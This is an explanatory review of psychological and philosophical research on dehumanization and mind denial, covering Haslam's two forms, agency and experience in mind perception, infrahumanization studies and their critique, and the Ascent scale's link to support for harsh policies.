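# Dehumanization and the denial of mind to exploited human groups

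## What does it mean to dehumanize people or deny that they have full minds?

Dehumanization means regarding or treating people as less than human. It often involves mind denial, which means seeing people as less able to think, plan or feel than they are. Scholars study both mainly in connection with racism, slavery, war and genocide, though psychologists now also look for milder versions in ordinary life.

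Popular and scholarly writers described the peoples they called "savage" as having little reason or self-restraint and as able to bear unusual amounts of pain. Haslam (2006), in *Dehumanization*, takes this description from Gustav Jahoda's 1999 catalogue of how writers have portrayed ethnic and racial outsiders.

One person may write that a group does not feel pain as others do, another may believe it, and a third may act on it. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner, whose scheme appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025), calls these rhetorical, cognitive and behavioural dehumanization. Each can occur without the others. A pamphleteer can make the claim about pain to defend a policy without believing it. A planter can believe it and never say so. An official can work prisoners to death while knowing what they feel. Historical records mostly preserve words and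 deeds, so historians usually have to infer the belief, and a vicious phrase is weaker evidence of it than it seems.

### Harm or belief

Philosophers disagree about what counts as dehumanization. On the harms-based approach, dehumanizing people means treating them in a way that damages their humanity. Martha Nussbaum lists capacities she considers central to a fully human life, including bodily integrity, practical reason, emotion and affiliation with others. On her account, preventing a person from exercising these capacities dehumanizes them.

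Mari Mikkola defines a dehumanizing act as "an indefensible setback to some of our legitimate human interests" that is also a moral injury, meaning that it damages the realization and acknowledgement of the person's value. Her definition doesn't rely on any claim about a human essence. The the interests are ones that most members of our species share and that contribute to basic well-being, such as staying alive, keeping friends, or setting one's own plan of life. A white lie may wrong somebody without setting back any of these interests, so it need not count as dehumanizing. Enslavement sets back many of them, whatever the enslaver believes.

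The psychological approach defines dehumanizing people as thinking of them as less than human. David Livingstone Smith, one of its main defenders, objects that the harms-based view fails to distinguish dehumanization from the damage it does. If dehumanization is the harm itself, the question of whether it leads to harm is trivial. To explain atrocities, researchers need to find out whether beliefs about the victims contribute to violence, which requires identifying those beliefs separately from the violence.

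The harms-based view has the advantage that the victim's injury does not depend on what the perpetrator thought. But Peter Singer's account of mistreatment raises an objection to it. He holds that mistreatment is wrong because it frustrates the victim's interests, such as the interest in not suffering, regardless of the victim's species. On that view, calling an act "dehumanizing" adds little to calling it "cruel". Some philosophers accept both senses of dehumanization. Nussbaum writes in places that one can objectify people by treating them as things or by seeing them as things, and Kronfeldner's scheme allows for both senses. Writers can use both as long as they say which one they mean.

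### Denying humanity altogether, or by degrees

Those who take the psychological approach also disagree about what dehumanizers believe. Smith thinks they believe that their victims have a "subhuman essence". The victims inherit this essence and can never lose it, and it explains how they behave ("subhumans are dangerous"). On this view the belief is categorical, so a person either has the essence or lacks it, and a human appearance may hide it.

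In other categorical theories, the dehumanizer can know that the victims are biologically human. The philosopher Ben Phillips argues that besides the biological concept of a human, people have a moral concept of a "true" human, who is deeply committed to good values. In his studies, participants tended to agree that serial killers are not true humans, even if they are biologically human.

Most social psychologists have studied denial by degree, in which the perceiver grants that others are human but rates them as less human than some other people. One example is infrahumanization, the tendency to attribute emotions such as guilt or nostalgia more to one's own group than to another. Smith thinks this is the wrong thing to study. He points out that Nazi ideologues regarded Jews as intelligent and highly competent, and that other persecutors have seen their victims as demons with more than human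 powers. Neither belief seems to involve rating the victims low on human traits. His argument is strong against any theory that reduces dehumanization to a low opinion of people's abilities, but weaker against one that distinguishes several human qualities, since a perceiver can deny one and grant another.

### Haslam's animalistic and mechanistic forms

In his review, Haslam objected that most writers on dehumanization had never specified what the dehumanizer denies. His own theory starts from two ordinary meanings of "human". The word can refer to whatever separates humans from other animals, or to what is typical of or central to humans, whether or not animals share it. He compares wings, which are a core feature of birds but a poor way to tell them from other creatures. Curiosity may likewise be central to people without distinguishing them from other animals.

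Each meaning yields a form of dehumanization:

| | Animalistic | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|
| What the perceiver denies | Refinement, civility, moral sensibility, self-control, higher cognition | Emotional responsiveness, warmth, openness and curiosity, individual agency, depth |
| How the person then appears | Coarse, childlike, unintelligent, driven by appetite | Inert, cold, rigid, passive, interchangeable |
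| Implied comparison | Animals | Objects or machines |
| Usual emotion | Disgust or contempt | Indifference |
| Typical settings | Ethnic conflict, disability | Medicine, technology |

The evidence for two meanings comes from ratings of personality traits. In three studies, Haslam and his colleagues asked participants how far each trait was unique to humans and how far it was part of human nature. The two sets of ratings were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated. Participants rated traits such as "analytical", "artistic" and "absentminded" as uniquely human, and "curious", "passionate" and "sociable" as part of human nature. They also expected the uniquely human traits to vary between people and to appear late in childhood, which may be why animalistic dehumanization so often leads to calling adults children.

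In a timed association task, Stephen Loughnan and Haslam found that participants linked artists more with animals and businesspeople more with automata. Haslam argued that both forms of dehumanization can be mild and occur without hatred or conflict, and that someone can apply both to the same person.

The "savage" seems to be a case of both. The supposed lack of reason and self-restraint fits the animalistic form exactly, but the supposed insensitivity to pain does not, because people readily grant animals basic feelings such as fear and pleasure, and pain would seem to be another. Haslam quotes a similar mixture from a historical study of attitudes to people then called "feeble-minded", whom their contemporaries presumed to be governed by instinct and insensitive to pain. Asking which mental capacities the perceiver denies, instead of comparing the target to an animal or machine, helps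 to describe such cases.

### Agency and experience

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, used online surveys to ask the public how the mental capacities of thirteen characters compared. The characters were a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old infant, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, the respondent, a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot built to interact socially. Eighteen surveys each covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans, and presented all 78 possible pairs of characters. For each pair, the respondent marked on a five-point scale which character had more of that capacity. Six other surveys asked for personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more.

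The researchers analysed 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people. According to *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), the respondents found the survey through psychology research websites and were 64 per cent female, 78 per cent white and 70 per cent Christian, with an average age of 30. The sample was large but self-selected, and it provides little evidence about how people in other societies or centuries divide up the mind.

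A factor analysis, which looks for groups of ratings that rise and fall together across the characters, produced two dimensions. Experience, the ability to feel, covered eleven capacities, most clearly hunger, fear and pain. Agency, the ability to plan and act, covered seven, including self-control, morality, memory and planning. Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) reports that respondents rated themselves and other ordinary adults highest on both dimensions and the dead woman lowest on both. They rated the infant high on experience and low on agency, and God the reverse. They rated the fetus and the man in a vegetative state low on agency and middling on experience, and animals lower than humans on agency. They rated the robot moderate on agency and very low on experience, according to a summary in *Robots with Display Screens*, a later study of how people perceive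 robots.

The two dimensions may be less separate than their labels suggest. Experience accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in ratings and Agency for only 8. Hunger belonged clearly to Experience and self-control to Agency, but consciousness, pride and thought belonged almost equally to both. *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* (2022) argues that a single dimension is enough. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* (2025), however, again found that American adults distinguished sharply between bodily sensation and cognition, and it found two further factors when those adults judged infants and children. The distinction between feeling and thinking has held up fairly well, but the exact number of dimensions is still unsettled.

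The distinction is useful because it is connected with moral judgment, with agency bringing responsibility and experience bringing protection from harm. In one of the personal questions, Gray and colleagues asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. The answers correlated strongly with agency (0.82) and only weakly with experience (0.22). They also asked which character it would be more painful to harm, and those answers correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and weakly with agency (0.26). Gray and colleagues relate this to Aristotle's distinction between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, to whom others can do right or wrong.

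The two parts of the claim about the savage therefore have different consequences. If a people lacks reason, others may claim the right to govern it, though they should also blame it less. If it scarcely feels pain, hurting it matters less. Perhaps the worst combination for victims is to be granted full agency but denied experience, because they are then seen as deserving punishment while their suffering does not count.

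This is an extrapolation that the survey only partly supports. The survey's correlations are across thirteen characters, none of which represented an ethnic group or an enemy, and it recorded what people said about imaginary choices. It shows which kinds of perceived mind go with which moral attitudes, but not that lowering someone's estimate of a group's feelings would make that person crueller.

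Agency and experience also match Haslam's two forms only roughly. Gray and colleagues classify self-control, morality and thought as agency, while Haslam classifies them as uniquely human traits, so animalistic dehumanization looks much like a denial of agency. Mechanistic dehumanization, which denies people emotion, looks much like a denial of experience. But Haslam lists "individual agency" under human nature. He means having a will of one's own rather than being a passive and replaceable part, so denying it makes a person seem like a machine rather than an animal.

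### From massacres to everyday attitudes

Psychologists began studying dehumanization by looking at mass killings. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers shot unarmed villagers, mostly women, children and old men, in the Vietnamese hamlet of My Lai. Unofficial counts of the dead ran as high as 500. Writing in 1973, the social psychologist Herbert Kelman asked what had weakened the restraints that normally stop people from killing. He thought it was a mistake to look for an overpowering hatred in the killers.

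Kelman and Hamilton (1989), in *The My Lai Massacre*, explain the killings through three processes. Authorization makes soldiers feel that the choice is not theirs. Routinization breaks the work into steps that leave no occasion for moral questions. Dehumanization deprives the victims, in the killers' eyes, of identity (being distinct individuals who make choices) and of community (belonging to a network of people who care for one another). Kelman (2005), in *The policy context of torture*, applied the same account to torturers. Neither work presents dehumanization as a sufficient explanation.

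Albert Bandura proposed a more general theory, based on the individual conscience. He argued that people usually refrain from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it, and he used the term "moral disengagement" for the mental steps by which they harm others without blaming themselves. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) describes four kinds of step. People can redescribe the act as righteous or give it a harmless name; shift or spread the responsibility; play down the consequences; or blame the victims or think of them as less than human. Bandura considered redescribing the act the most powerful of these, because it replaces self-reproach with pride. Dehumanization is therefore only one of several mechanisms in the theory that did most to make it a standard explanation of cruelty, and a perpetrator convinced of a noble cause may not need it.

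In the early 2000s, researchers turned to laboratory studies and to attitudes that people might hold without noticing. Haslam's review, from this period, reports that undergraduates attributed more of the traits of human nature to themselves than to the average student. He counts this as a possible sign of mechanistic dehumanization in everyday comparisons, which are far removed from massacres like My Lai. In a later chapter on the history of the field, he treats the growing breadth of definitions and measures as a problem in itself. Nour Kteily and colleagues returned to the older, cruder kind of denial in 2015 with the Ascent scale, a 0 to 100 slider on which people openly rate how "evolved" a group is.

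## Do people quietly attribute less humanity to other groups?

Many people who would never place a foreign nation low on the Ascent scale may still think its members have a less rich inner life than their own. Since 2000, psychologists have looked for such beliefs indirectly, by asking which emotions or character traits a group's members have and counting how many of these are qualities that people regard as exclusively human. Other researchers have measured associations that people may not notice in themselves, or have recorded brain activity. All of these methods have produced evidence of subtle dehumanization. Since 2021, however, psychologists at the University of York have argued that the lists of emotions and traits mostly measure a preference for one's own group.

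### Lists of emotions

The psychologist Jacques-Philippe Leyens and his colleagues pioneered the study of infrahumanization. Leyens chose the name because it implies a lesser humanity without placing anyone outside the species. People commonly think that animals share "primary" emotions such as fear and happiness, but that only humans have "secondary" ones such as guilt, pride and nostalgia. In three early studies, students from the Canary Islands and mainland Spain chose emotions to describe each group. They considered secondary emotions more typical of their own group but attributed primary emotions about equally to both, according to *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization* (Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues, 2023).

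The students might simply have been favoring their own group. Leyens and his colleagues wrote in 2001 that a mere positivity effect "would lose its interest and originality", so they included unpleasant secondary emotions in the lists. A student who only wanted to praise her own group should have given those to the other group. But Enock, Tipper and Over (2021) recount in *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution* that participants gave their own group more of the secondary emotions, whether pleasant or unpleasant. The claim that infrahumanization differs from ordinary prejudice depends on this result.

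Other researchers found the same pattern when Belgians and Spaniards judged North Africans, then a stigmatized minority in both places. Children as young as six showed it when they judged how two nations reacted to football results. There was also some evidence that the pattern affected behavior. People responded more generously to someone who expressed secondary emotions, but only if that person belonged to their own group.

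The word lists were a weak point from the start. Some studies classed "enjoyment" as uniquely human and "joy" as not, and the classification of "happiness" varied between studies. People also see secondary emotions as less visible, longer lasting, more complex, more closely tied to morality and later to develop in childhood than primary ones. Someone who attributes few secondary emotions to a group may be judging it immature or immoral rather than less human. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues add that participants may be thinking of a group's situation. They might assume that a poor minority feels shame and resentment because of how others treat it, which would raise its score for secondary emotions even if no one saw it as more human.

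### Lists of traits

In a similar task based on Haslam's two forms of dehumanization, participants rate how typical various character traits are of a group. Researchers count low ratings on uniquely human traits as animalistic dehumanization and low ratings on human-nature traits as mechanistic dehumanization.

Researchers in Australia asked Anglo-Australian and ethnic Chinese participants to rate both groups. Both attributed fewer human-nature traits to the Chinese and fewer uniquely human traits to the Anglo-Australians. If lower scores indicate dehumanization, as the theory assumes, each group was dehumanizing itself as well as the other. Enock, Flavell and colleagues (2021), in *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics*, think stereotypes explain this better, since two groups can share the same stereotypes about themselves and each other.

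In another study, Italian participants seemed to dehumanize Haitians as animal-like and Japanese people as machine-like, and those who did so more were less willing to help after earthquakes in the two countries. Researchers have also used the method to study views of criminals. One questionnaire asked whether an offender seemed "rational and logical" or lacked self-restraint "like an animal", and the answers predicted how severely participants wanted to punish him. In a related task, participants rated how well words such as "person" and "civilian", or "beast" and "mongrel", described sex offenders. But "mongrel" is also an insult, so a participant who loathes sex offenders has reason to say it fits them, whatever he believes about their nature.

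### Ape associations and brain scans

Goff and colleagues (2008) studied the old racist comparison of Black people with apes. They looked for an implicit association between Black Americans and apes, meaning a mental link that a person need not endorse or even be aware of, and examined how it bears on judgments of police violence. Scholars often cite this work when they connect dehumanization with police brutality.

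An association of this kind can matter without being a belief. Someone who grew up among racist caricatures may connect the two ideas quickly and still reject the comparison with disgust. If the link makes him more tolerant of a beating, that is a real harm, but it doesn't show that he thinks the victim lacks a human mind. The comparison is also degrading in itself, so it raises the same difficulty as "mongrel". To isolate the effect of denying humanity, researchers need to compare the ape image with an equally degrading human one.

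Harris and Fiske (2006) proposed that dehumanizing people means overlooking their mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. This is much closer to mind denial than leaving an adjective out of a group's description. Their best-known evidence came from brain imaging. When participants saw groups that disgusted them, such as homeless people and drug users, the medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in perceiving people socially, did not respond as usual.

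A weak response in this brain region does not establish that participants saw no mind in a homeless man. That inference would be safe only if the region always responded when a person recognized a mind and did nothing else. A weak response could also mean that participants looked away, lost interest, or avoided thinking about what the man felt because they knew it would be painful. Those reactions may well lead to neglect, but they differ from believing that he feels nothing. Researchers cannot tell them apart from a scan unless they also ask participants what he might be thinking or feeling.

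Disgust may not have a special link to dehumanization either. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues review later research that found anger and fear were associated with direct denials of human status as strongly as disgust was. People felt anger and fear towards groups they considered evil and threatening, which implies that they saw those groups as having intentions.

### Uniquely human vices

The York objection starts from the fact that cruelty, envy and arrogance are human qualities too. Most people wouldn't call a frog corrupt. If the lists leave such qualities out, then "human" on the questionnaire means roughly "good", and anyone who dislikes a group will appear to dehumanize it. (Harriet Over, one of the York psychologists, has a wider critique of dehumanization as a cause of violence, which is a separate matter.)

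Suppose members of one group rate their own group and a rival group from 0 to 100 on eight uniquely human traits. The numbers are invented.

| Trait | Own group | Rival group |
|---|---|---|
| Cultured | 70 | 55 |
| Moral | 65 | 50 |
| Open-minded | 70 | 50 |
| Creative | 75 | 65 |
| Average of the pleasant traits | 70 | 55 |
| Corrupt | 30 | 45 |
| Arrogant | 40 | 55 |
| Bitter | 30 | 45 |
| Stingy | 20 | 35 |
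| Average of the unpleasant traits | 30 | 45 |
| Average of all eight | 50 | 50 |

A researcher who used only the pleasant traits would find a 15-point gap and report dehumanization. With all eight traits, the gap is zero. In both cases, the participants like their own group better but think both groups are equally human.

A balanced list can still detect the denial of humanity. Preference raises the own group's lead by *p* on pleasant traits and lowers it by *p* on unpleasant ones, while denial raises it by *d* on both. The lead is therefore *d* + *p* on pleasant traits and *d* − *p* on unpleasant ones, and the average of the two is *d*. In the table, *p* is 15 and *d* is 0. If the participants had rated the rivals at only 20 on the unpleasant traits, their own group would have led by 15 points on the pleasant traits and 10 on the unpleasant ones, and *d* would have been 12.5. This calculation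 assumes that preference is equally strong for both kinds of trait, which may not be true of every group.

Enock and colleagues first checked that people regard vices as human. Thirty participants rated sixty traits on how far each applied to humans rather than to other species, robots or angels. On a scale where 50 meant "just humans", "corrupt" scored 39.0 and "cultured" 38.3 when the comparison was with other species. Participants saw humans as more jealous and selfish than robots, but also as more generous and warm. When the comparison was with angels, nearly all of the twenty traits rated most human were faults. What people count as distinctively human therefore depends on the comparison, and Haslam's two senses of humanness may partly reflect the two questions he asked.

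Seven experiments followed, each with 130 participants. In the first three, British supporters and opponents of leaving the European Union rated their own side and the other. On balanced lists, the two sides received about the same overall ratings, because participants gave the desirable traits to their own side and the undesirable ones to the other. On a list of traits that distinguish humans from angels, participants rated the opposing side as far more "human" than their own, with averages of 44.3 and 18.4. Yet they placed their opponents lower on the Ascent scale.

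The other four experiments added traits that humans share with animals or robots, and asked about immigrants and criminals. Participants' preference for their own group again explained most of the results, but not all. When the researchers combined the two experiments that compared humans with animals, how much participants favoured their own group still depended slightly on whether a trait was uniquely human. The effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.04, compared with 0.325 for desirability. Enock and colleagues don't count this as support for Haslam, because participants favoured their own group on the shared traits too. Their reading is fair, because the theory predicts a difference only on human traits. A defender of the theory could reply that a little denial of humanity combined with a strong preference for one's own group might produce similar results.

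The results for emotions seemed harder to explain away, because Leyens had included unpleasant ones. The York researchers answer that an unpleasant emotion can still reflect well on the person who feels it. Guilt and remorse, for example, show that someone cares about having done wrong, so attributing them to one's own group is a kind of praise. Leyens had controlled for how pleasant an emotion feels, but not for how it makes a person treat others.

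Enock and colleagues tested this in thirteen experiments with 1,690 participants. The first six used emotions like those in the older studies and partly reproduced the older results. Participants thought Muslims (as rated by Christians), child molesters, climate change deniers and people who broke Covid-19 social distancing rules felt fewer uniquely human emotions, both pleasant and unpleasant. They also thought these groups felt less of some emotions that humans share with animals, which infrahumanization theory does not predict.

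In the next six experiments, the researchers replaced words such as "regret" and "melancholy" with "arrogance", "contempt", "scorn" and "schadenfreude", which people consider just as human but don't admire. Participants attributed more of the antisocial human emotions to each of the six out-groups and more of the prosocial ones to their own group. For climate change deniers and people who ignored social distancing, the total for uniquely human emotions was higher than for the participants' own group. In the thirteenth experiment, strangers guessed the number of dots in a series of pictures, and the researchers then sorted them into two meaningless groups. Participants showed the same preference for their own group, even though the groups had no history of conflict or stereotypes.

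Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues (2025) examined how much of the older research shares this flaw in *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?* They collected 152 studies that compared primary with secondary emotions, and had three separate groups of 200 people rate 250 emotion words for how human, how pleasant or how prosocial they were. In 79.6 per cent of the studies, the secondary emotions were significantly more prosocial than the primary ones. The figure was 95.5 per cent among the studies in the ten most cited papers. This doesn't prove that preference caused all of these results, but very few of the best-known studies can rule it out.

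### Vaes's reply

Jeroen Vaes, one of the researchers who developed infrahumanization theory, thinks that the York experiments missed a real effect. In *Dehumanization after all* (2023), he objects to using a short list of traits that other people have already classified as human, because participants may disagree with the classification. In earlier work, he and Maria Paola Paladino told people that certain traits were typical of their own group or of another one. People judged the same traits more human when told that the traits were typical of their own group.

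Vaes asked each participant to rate all sixty York traits for how typical they were of the average UK national, how typical they were of the average immigrant, how good or bad they were, and how human they were. The humanness ratings compared humans with other species in one study and with robots in the other. For each participant, Vaes calculated the correlation between how typical the traits were of a group and how human the participant thought they were, statistically removing the influence of how good or bad the participant considered them.

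The traits that participants thought typical of UK nationals were on average slightly more human than those they thought typical of immigrants. The difference was 0.68 standard deviations in the comparison with animals and 0.28 in the comparison with robots. Each study had 127 participants, though a few gave answers too uniform to analyse.

The York experiments on immigrants recruited right-wing voters who supported leaving the European Union, but his studies did not select participants by politics. His participants associated good traits more with immigrants than with their own compatriots. This counts strongly in his favour, because simple dislike of immigrants can hardly explain the result when the participants seem to have liked them better.

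But the correlations behind these differences were tiny. Their averages ranged from −0.07 to 0.08, so the humanness of a trait typically explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how typical participants thought the trait was. Vaes points out that correlations within one person's answers are usually small, because single answers are unreliable, and that many small correlations can add up to a dependable difference. That answers the worry that the effect is due to chance, but the effect is still small, and it remains unclear what it consists of.

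The difference was greater for bad traits than for good ones. Vaes takes this to mean that people excuse their own group's faults as "only human". Stereotypes could also explain it. In the York ratings, the faults rated most human included "corrupt", "arrogant" and "superficial", and those rated least human included "uncultured", "unrefined" and "unsophisticated". A participant who thinks of the British as arrogant and of immigrants as poorly educated would produce the same result without comparing anyone's humanity. Controlling for whether a trait is good or bad does not account for stereotypes about class or schooling.

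His earlier finding with Paladino also affects what the method measures. If people regard whatever traits their own group has as especially human, the correlation shows that they base their idea of humanity on their own group. That bias could make outsiders seem less fully human, but it is different from holding a fixed idea of a human mind and deciding that outsiders lack parts of it.

### A test with children

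The newest test used lists designed to avoid the York objection. Hui and Kung (2026), in *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children's Evaluation*, studied 235 children in Hong Kong aged nine to twelve. An experimenter described four imaginary classmates to each child. Two of them, a boy and a girl, had toys and playmates typical of their sex, and the other two had those typical of the other sex. The children then rated how often each classmate felt happiness, surprise, fear and sadness, which animals may also feel, and pride, hope, regret and guilt, which people consider more human. They also rated each classmate on eight traits, half of them pleasant and half unpleasant.

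The children gave conforming and nonconforming classmates almost the same scores for uniquely human emotions. On a scale from 0 to 3, the averages were 1.38 and 1.36 for the two boys, and 1.39 and 1.41 for the two girls. Trait ratings were also similar. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses fit the data, favoured no denial of uniquely human emotions by about 13 to 1. This analysis is useful because failing to find a difference is often weak evidence that none exists.

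Ratings of primary emotions did differ. The children thought that both the boy and the girl felt more of these emotions when shown with dolls than with toy guns. This looks like a stereotype about girls and emotion, and it shows how easily such ratings can change for reasons unrelated to how human someone seems.

The study is especially useful because its results contrast with those of an earlier one. In 2025, Hui and Kung used similar imaginary classmates with children of the same ages. The children rated the nonconforming classmates as more animal-like and used fewer words for thoughts and feelings when talking about them. Children therefore attributed less humanity to nonconforming classmates on these two measures, but not on the balanced lists. The 2026 study used a new sample, and the researchers had not registered their plan in advance, so the contrast needs repeating with the same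 children on all four measures.

### Which findings survive

People give other groups less credit for admirable human feelings and traits, and the York experiments confirm this as firmly as anything in the older literature. This is a real failure to recognize minds, because someone who assumes that immigrants feel little hope, tenderness or remorse underestimates what they feel, even if he does so out of dislike. But he also tends to credit them with more scorn and arrogance, and he doesn't think they have less of a mind overall.

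The evidence is much weaker for the claim that people withhold emotions from outsiders because those emotions are human. Researchers who considered prosociality when choosing their lists of emotions have mostly failed to find the effect, and Hui and Kung cite an experiment in which it appeared only when the secondary emotions were also the more prosocial ones. Evidence for the supposed consequences has weakened as well. Bunce and colleagues describe later York work in which attributing secondary emotions to people was unrelated to helping them once prosociality was controlled for. When questionnaires included human vices as well as virtues, the human traits that participants attributed to criminals no longer predicted how harshly they wanted to punish them.

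Vaes's result is the best remaining evidence for a subtle bias about humanity that isn't just preference. It concerns traits rather than emotions, it is small, and stereotypes could explain it. The York experiments don't undermine the ape association or the brain-imaging result, because neither depends on balanced lists of adjectives. However, these two findings aren't direct evidence of what people believe about another person's mind.

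The surviving measures also give conflicting results. In one study, Americans openly rated obese people as less human but attributed just as many secondary emotions to them. In another, participants attributed fewer mental states and human traits to people with physical disabilities, but not fewer human emotions. Researchers who find one of these forms of denial therefore cannot assume that the others are present.

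## Does openly rating a group as less than human predict support for violence?

People who openly rate a group as less than human are more likely than others to support torturing its members, bombing the places where they live or keeping them out of the country. In most studies this holds even among people who dislike the group equally. Much of the evidence comes from *The Ascent of Man* (Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues, 2015), which reports seven studies in the United States, Britain and Hungary. The researchers recorded what people said they supported and a few small acts, such as signing a petition, but did not study anyone who had committed violence.

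### The Ascent scale

Participants saw five silhouettes in a row, based on a popular picture of human evolution. An ape-like ancestor on all fours stood at the left and a modern human at the right, with more upright ancestors in between. The researchers left out colour and detail so that participants would not match the earlier figures to people with darker skin or hair. Participants read in the instructions that "some people seem highly evolved whereas others seem no different than lower animals." They then moved a slider beside each group's name to show how evolved they considered its average member, from 0 at the left to 100 at the right.

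The dehumanization score is the rating of one's own group minus the rating of the target group. An American who rates Americans 95 and Arabs 80 has a score of 15 for Arabs. Kteily and colleagues got much the same results when they used the target group's rating alone.

In the first study, 172 Americans rated thirteen groups. They gave Americans an average rating of 91.5 and rated Europeans (91.9) and Japanese people (91.1) about the same. The averages were lower for Chinese people (88.4), South Koreans (86.9), Mexican immigrants (83.7), Arabs (80.9) and Muslims (77.6).

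Averages can mislead here because many participants made no distinction between the groups. The table shows the spread of scores in several samples. The figures for Israelis and Palestinians come from *The enemy as animal* (Bruneau and Kteily, 2017), which surveyed both sides during the 2014 war in Gaza.

| Who rated whom | Average gap | Median gap | A quarter gave a gap of at least |
|---|---|---|---|
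| Americans rating Arabs, six months after the Boston bombing | 10.6 | 0 | 20 |
| Americans rating Arabs, about two weeks after the bombing | 15.6 | 0 | 25 |
| Non-Muslim Britons rating Muslims, days after the Woolwich murder | 21.0 | 2.5 | 40.5 |
| Hungarians rating Roma | 29.0 | 20 | 50 |
| Americans rating members of ISIS | 37.0 | 29 | 72 |
| Palestinians rating Israelis | 37.0 | 35.5 | 88 |
| Israelis rating Palestinians | 39.8 | 40 | 69 |

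At least half of the Americans did not rate Arabs below their own group, even after the bombing. The average gap came from a minority, some of whom gave Arabs very low ratings. Among Israelis and Palestinians at war, a large gap was typical.

The scale's instructions might have led people to rate some groups as less than human. To check this, the researchers showed the scale without any instructions to 96 other Americans, who gave Muslims 77.5, almost exactly the original figure. This rules out the wording as the cause but not the picture, since a row of figures from ape to human with a slider under it prompts people to rank groups even without instructions. The researchers also did not compare people who had used the scale with people who had not, so they could not tell whether using it makes such comparisons seem more acceptable.

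Ratings might also depend on which other groups are on the list. Bruneau and Kteily say that earlier American and Hungarian ratings stayed stable whatever the other groups were. The ratings of Arabs fit this claim, since the gap was 10.6 both on the first list, mainly of nationalities, and on a later one that included Jews, Christians and African Americans. It is less clear whether ratings are as stable in wartime. The Israeli list included members of Hamas, and the Palestinian list included both Israeli settlers and Israeli peace activists. Such strong contrasts could raise or lower the rating of the wider group.

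Ratings on the Ascent slider seem to reflect something more stable than a passing mood, though the evidence comes from only 57 people. When these Americans rated Arabs again four months later, their two Ascent scores correlated at 0.60. The correlation was 0.46 for infrahumanization, 0.24 for human-nature traits and about zero for uniquely human traits.

### Who gives low ratings, and what they support

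Social dominance orientation is a person's support for hierarchy between groups. Its parts include approval of superior groups actively dominating inferior ones and a milder opposition to equality. Among the 1,669 participants for whom Kteily and colleagues had the relevant data, approval of domination correlated at 0.41 with the Ascent gap but at only 0.15 with infrahumanization. The Ascent gap was less closely related to opposition to equality than to approval of domination.

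People who scored high on authoritarianism also tended to give lower ratings. In the first study, Ascent scores were almost uncorrelated with each of four measures of general empathy, so a person can feel compassion for unfortunate people in general and still rate Muslims low on the scale.

In the other studies, participants answered questions about policies and sometimes made small choices with real consequences. Americans who rated Arabs as further below Americans in humanity would have given Arabs a smaller share of a fixed number of visas. Many of them also felt less anger and guilt about an innocent Arab man whom American forces had held at Guantanamo for five years, and wanted to pay him less compensation.

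In Hungary, 906 people read a newspaper report about football hooligans who had gone to a Roma village, shouted obscenities at schoolchildren and threatened them with bottles. Participants who rated Roma as further below their own group in humanity felt less compassion for the children. They also wanted to spend less on integrating Roma and were more willing to restrict Roma people's access to jobs and social housing.

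The study of attitudes to ISIS included three measures of behaviour. Participants could add their worker ID to petitions, for example to increase military spending against ISIS, and could write a note of support to American soldiers. They also advised the researchers how to divide a small grant between two projects in Muslim communities in the United States, one to build schools and libraries and the other to increase police surveillance. The researchers expected people who see a group as animal-like to think education is wasted on it and to prefer control. Participants with larger Ascent gaps did recommend more of the grant for surveillance (a correlation of 0.36). But the grant was for Muslim communities in general, and the gap concerned ISIS, so those participants may have been quicker to associate these communities with ISIS.

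### What "predicts beyond prejudice" means

The Ascent slider might be just another way to express dislike. Researchers usually measure dislike with a "feeling thermometer", on which people say how warm or cold they feel towards a group, and its correlation with the Ascent gap is typically between 0.5 and 0.6.

To deal with this, researchers use multiple regression, which fits an equation to the answers:

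support for harsh treatment = *a* + *b* × (Ascent gap) + *c* × (dislike)

The fitted values of *a*, *b* and *c* are those that bring the equation's predictions closest to participants' answers. The number *b* is the expected difference in support for harsh treatment between two people who dislike the group equally but whose Ascent gaps differ by one point. When researchers write that dehumanization predicts something "beyond prejudice", they mean that *b* is reliably different from zero. Even then, *b* may be small, and it does not show that increasing a person's Ascent gap would increase their support for harsh treatment.

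The Hungarian study can serve as an example. The Ascent gap correlated at 0.38 with support for discrimination against Roma, dislike correlated at 0.32 with it, and the two predictors correlated at 0.53 with each other. If all three variables are put on a common scale, measured in standard deviations, then

*b* = (0.38 − 0.53 × 0.32) / (1 − 0.53²) ≈ 0.29

Among Hungarians who feel equally cold towards Roma, a gap in Ascent ratings that is one standard deviation larger (about 33 points) goes with 0.29 standard deviations more support for discrimination. Among those with the same gap, one standard deviation more dislike goes with 0.16 standard deviations more support. In this sample, Ascent ratings predict policy views better than dislike does.

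Controlling for prejudice never removes it completely from this comparison. A single thermometer rating is a noisy measure of dislike, and the Ascent gap can pick up whatever dislike the thermometer misses. If half of the variation in thermometer ratings were noise, correcting for it would reduce *b* from 0.29 to about 0.09. Noise in the Ascent ratings has the opposite effect, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 0.29.

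Support for torture and similar measures is a good test because, of the outcomes studied, it is closest to violence. In one American study, Kteily and colleagues asked 160 people whether they supported torture, waterboarding, attacks on civilians in the Middle East, and bombing an entire country that harboured anti-American terrorists. Participants with larger Ascent gaps for Arabs were more supportive. However, the link was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for prejudice, which they measured in this study with four questions, such as whether the participant would mind an Arab boss or neighbour.

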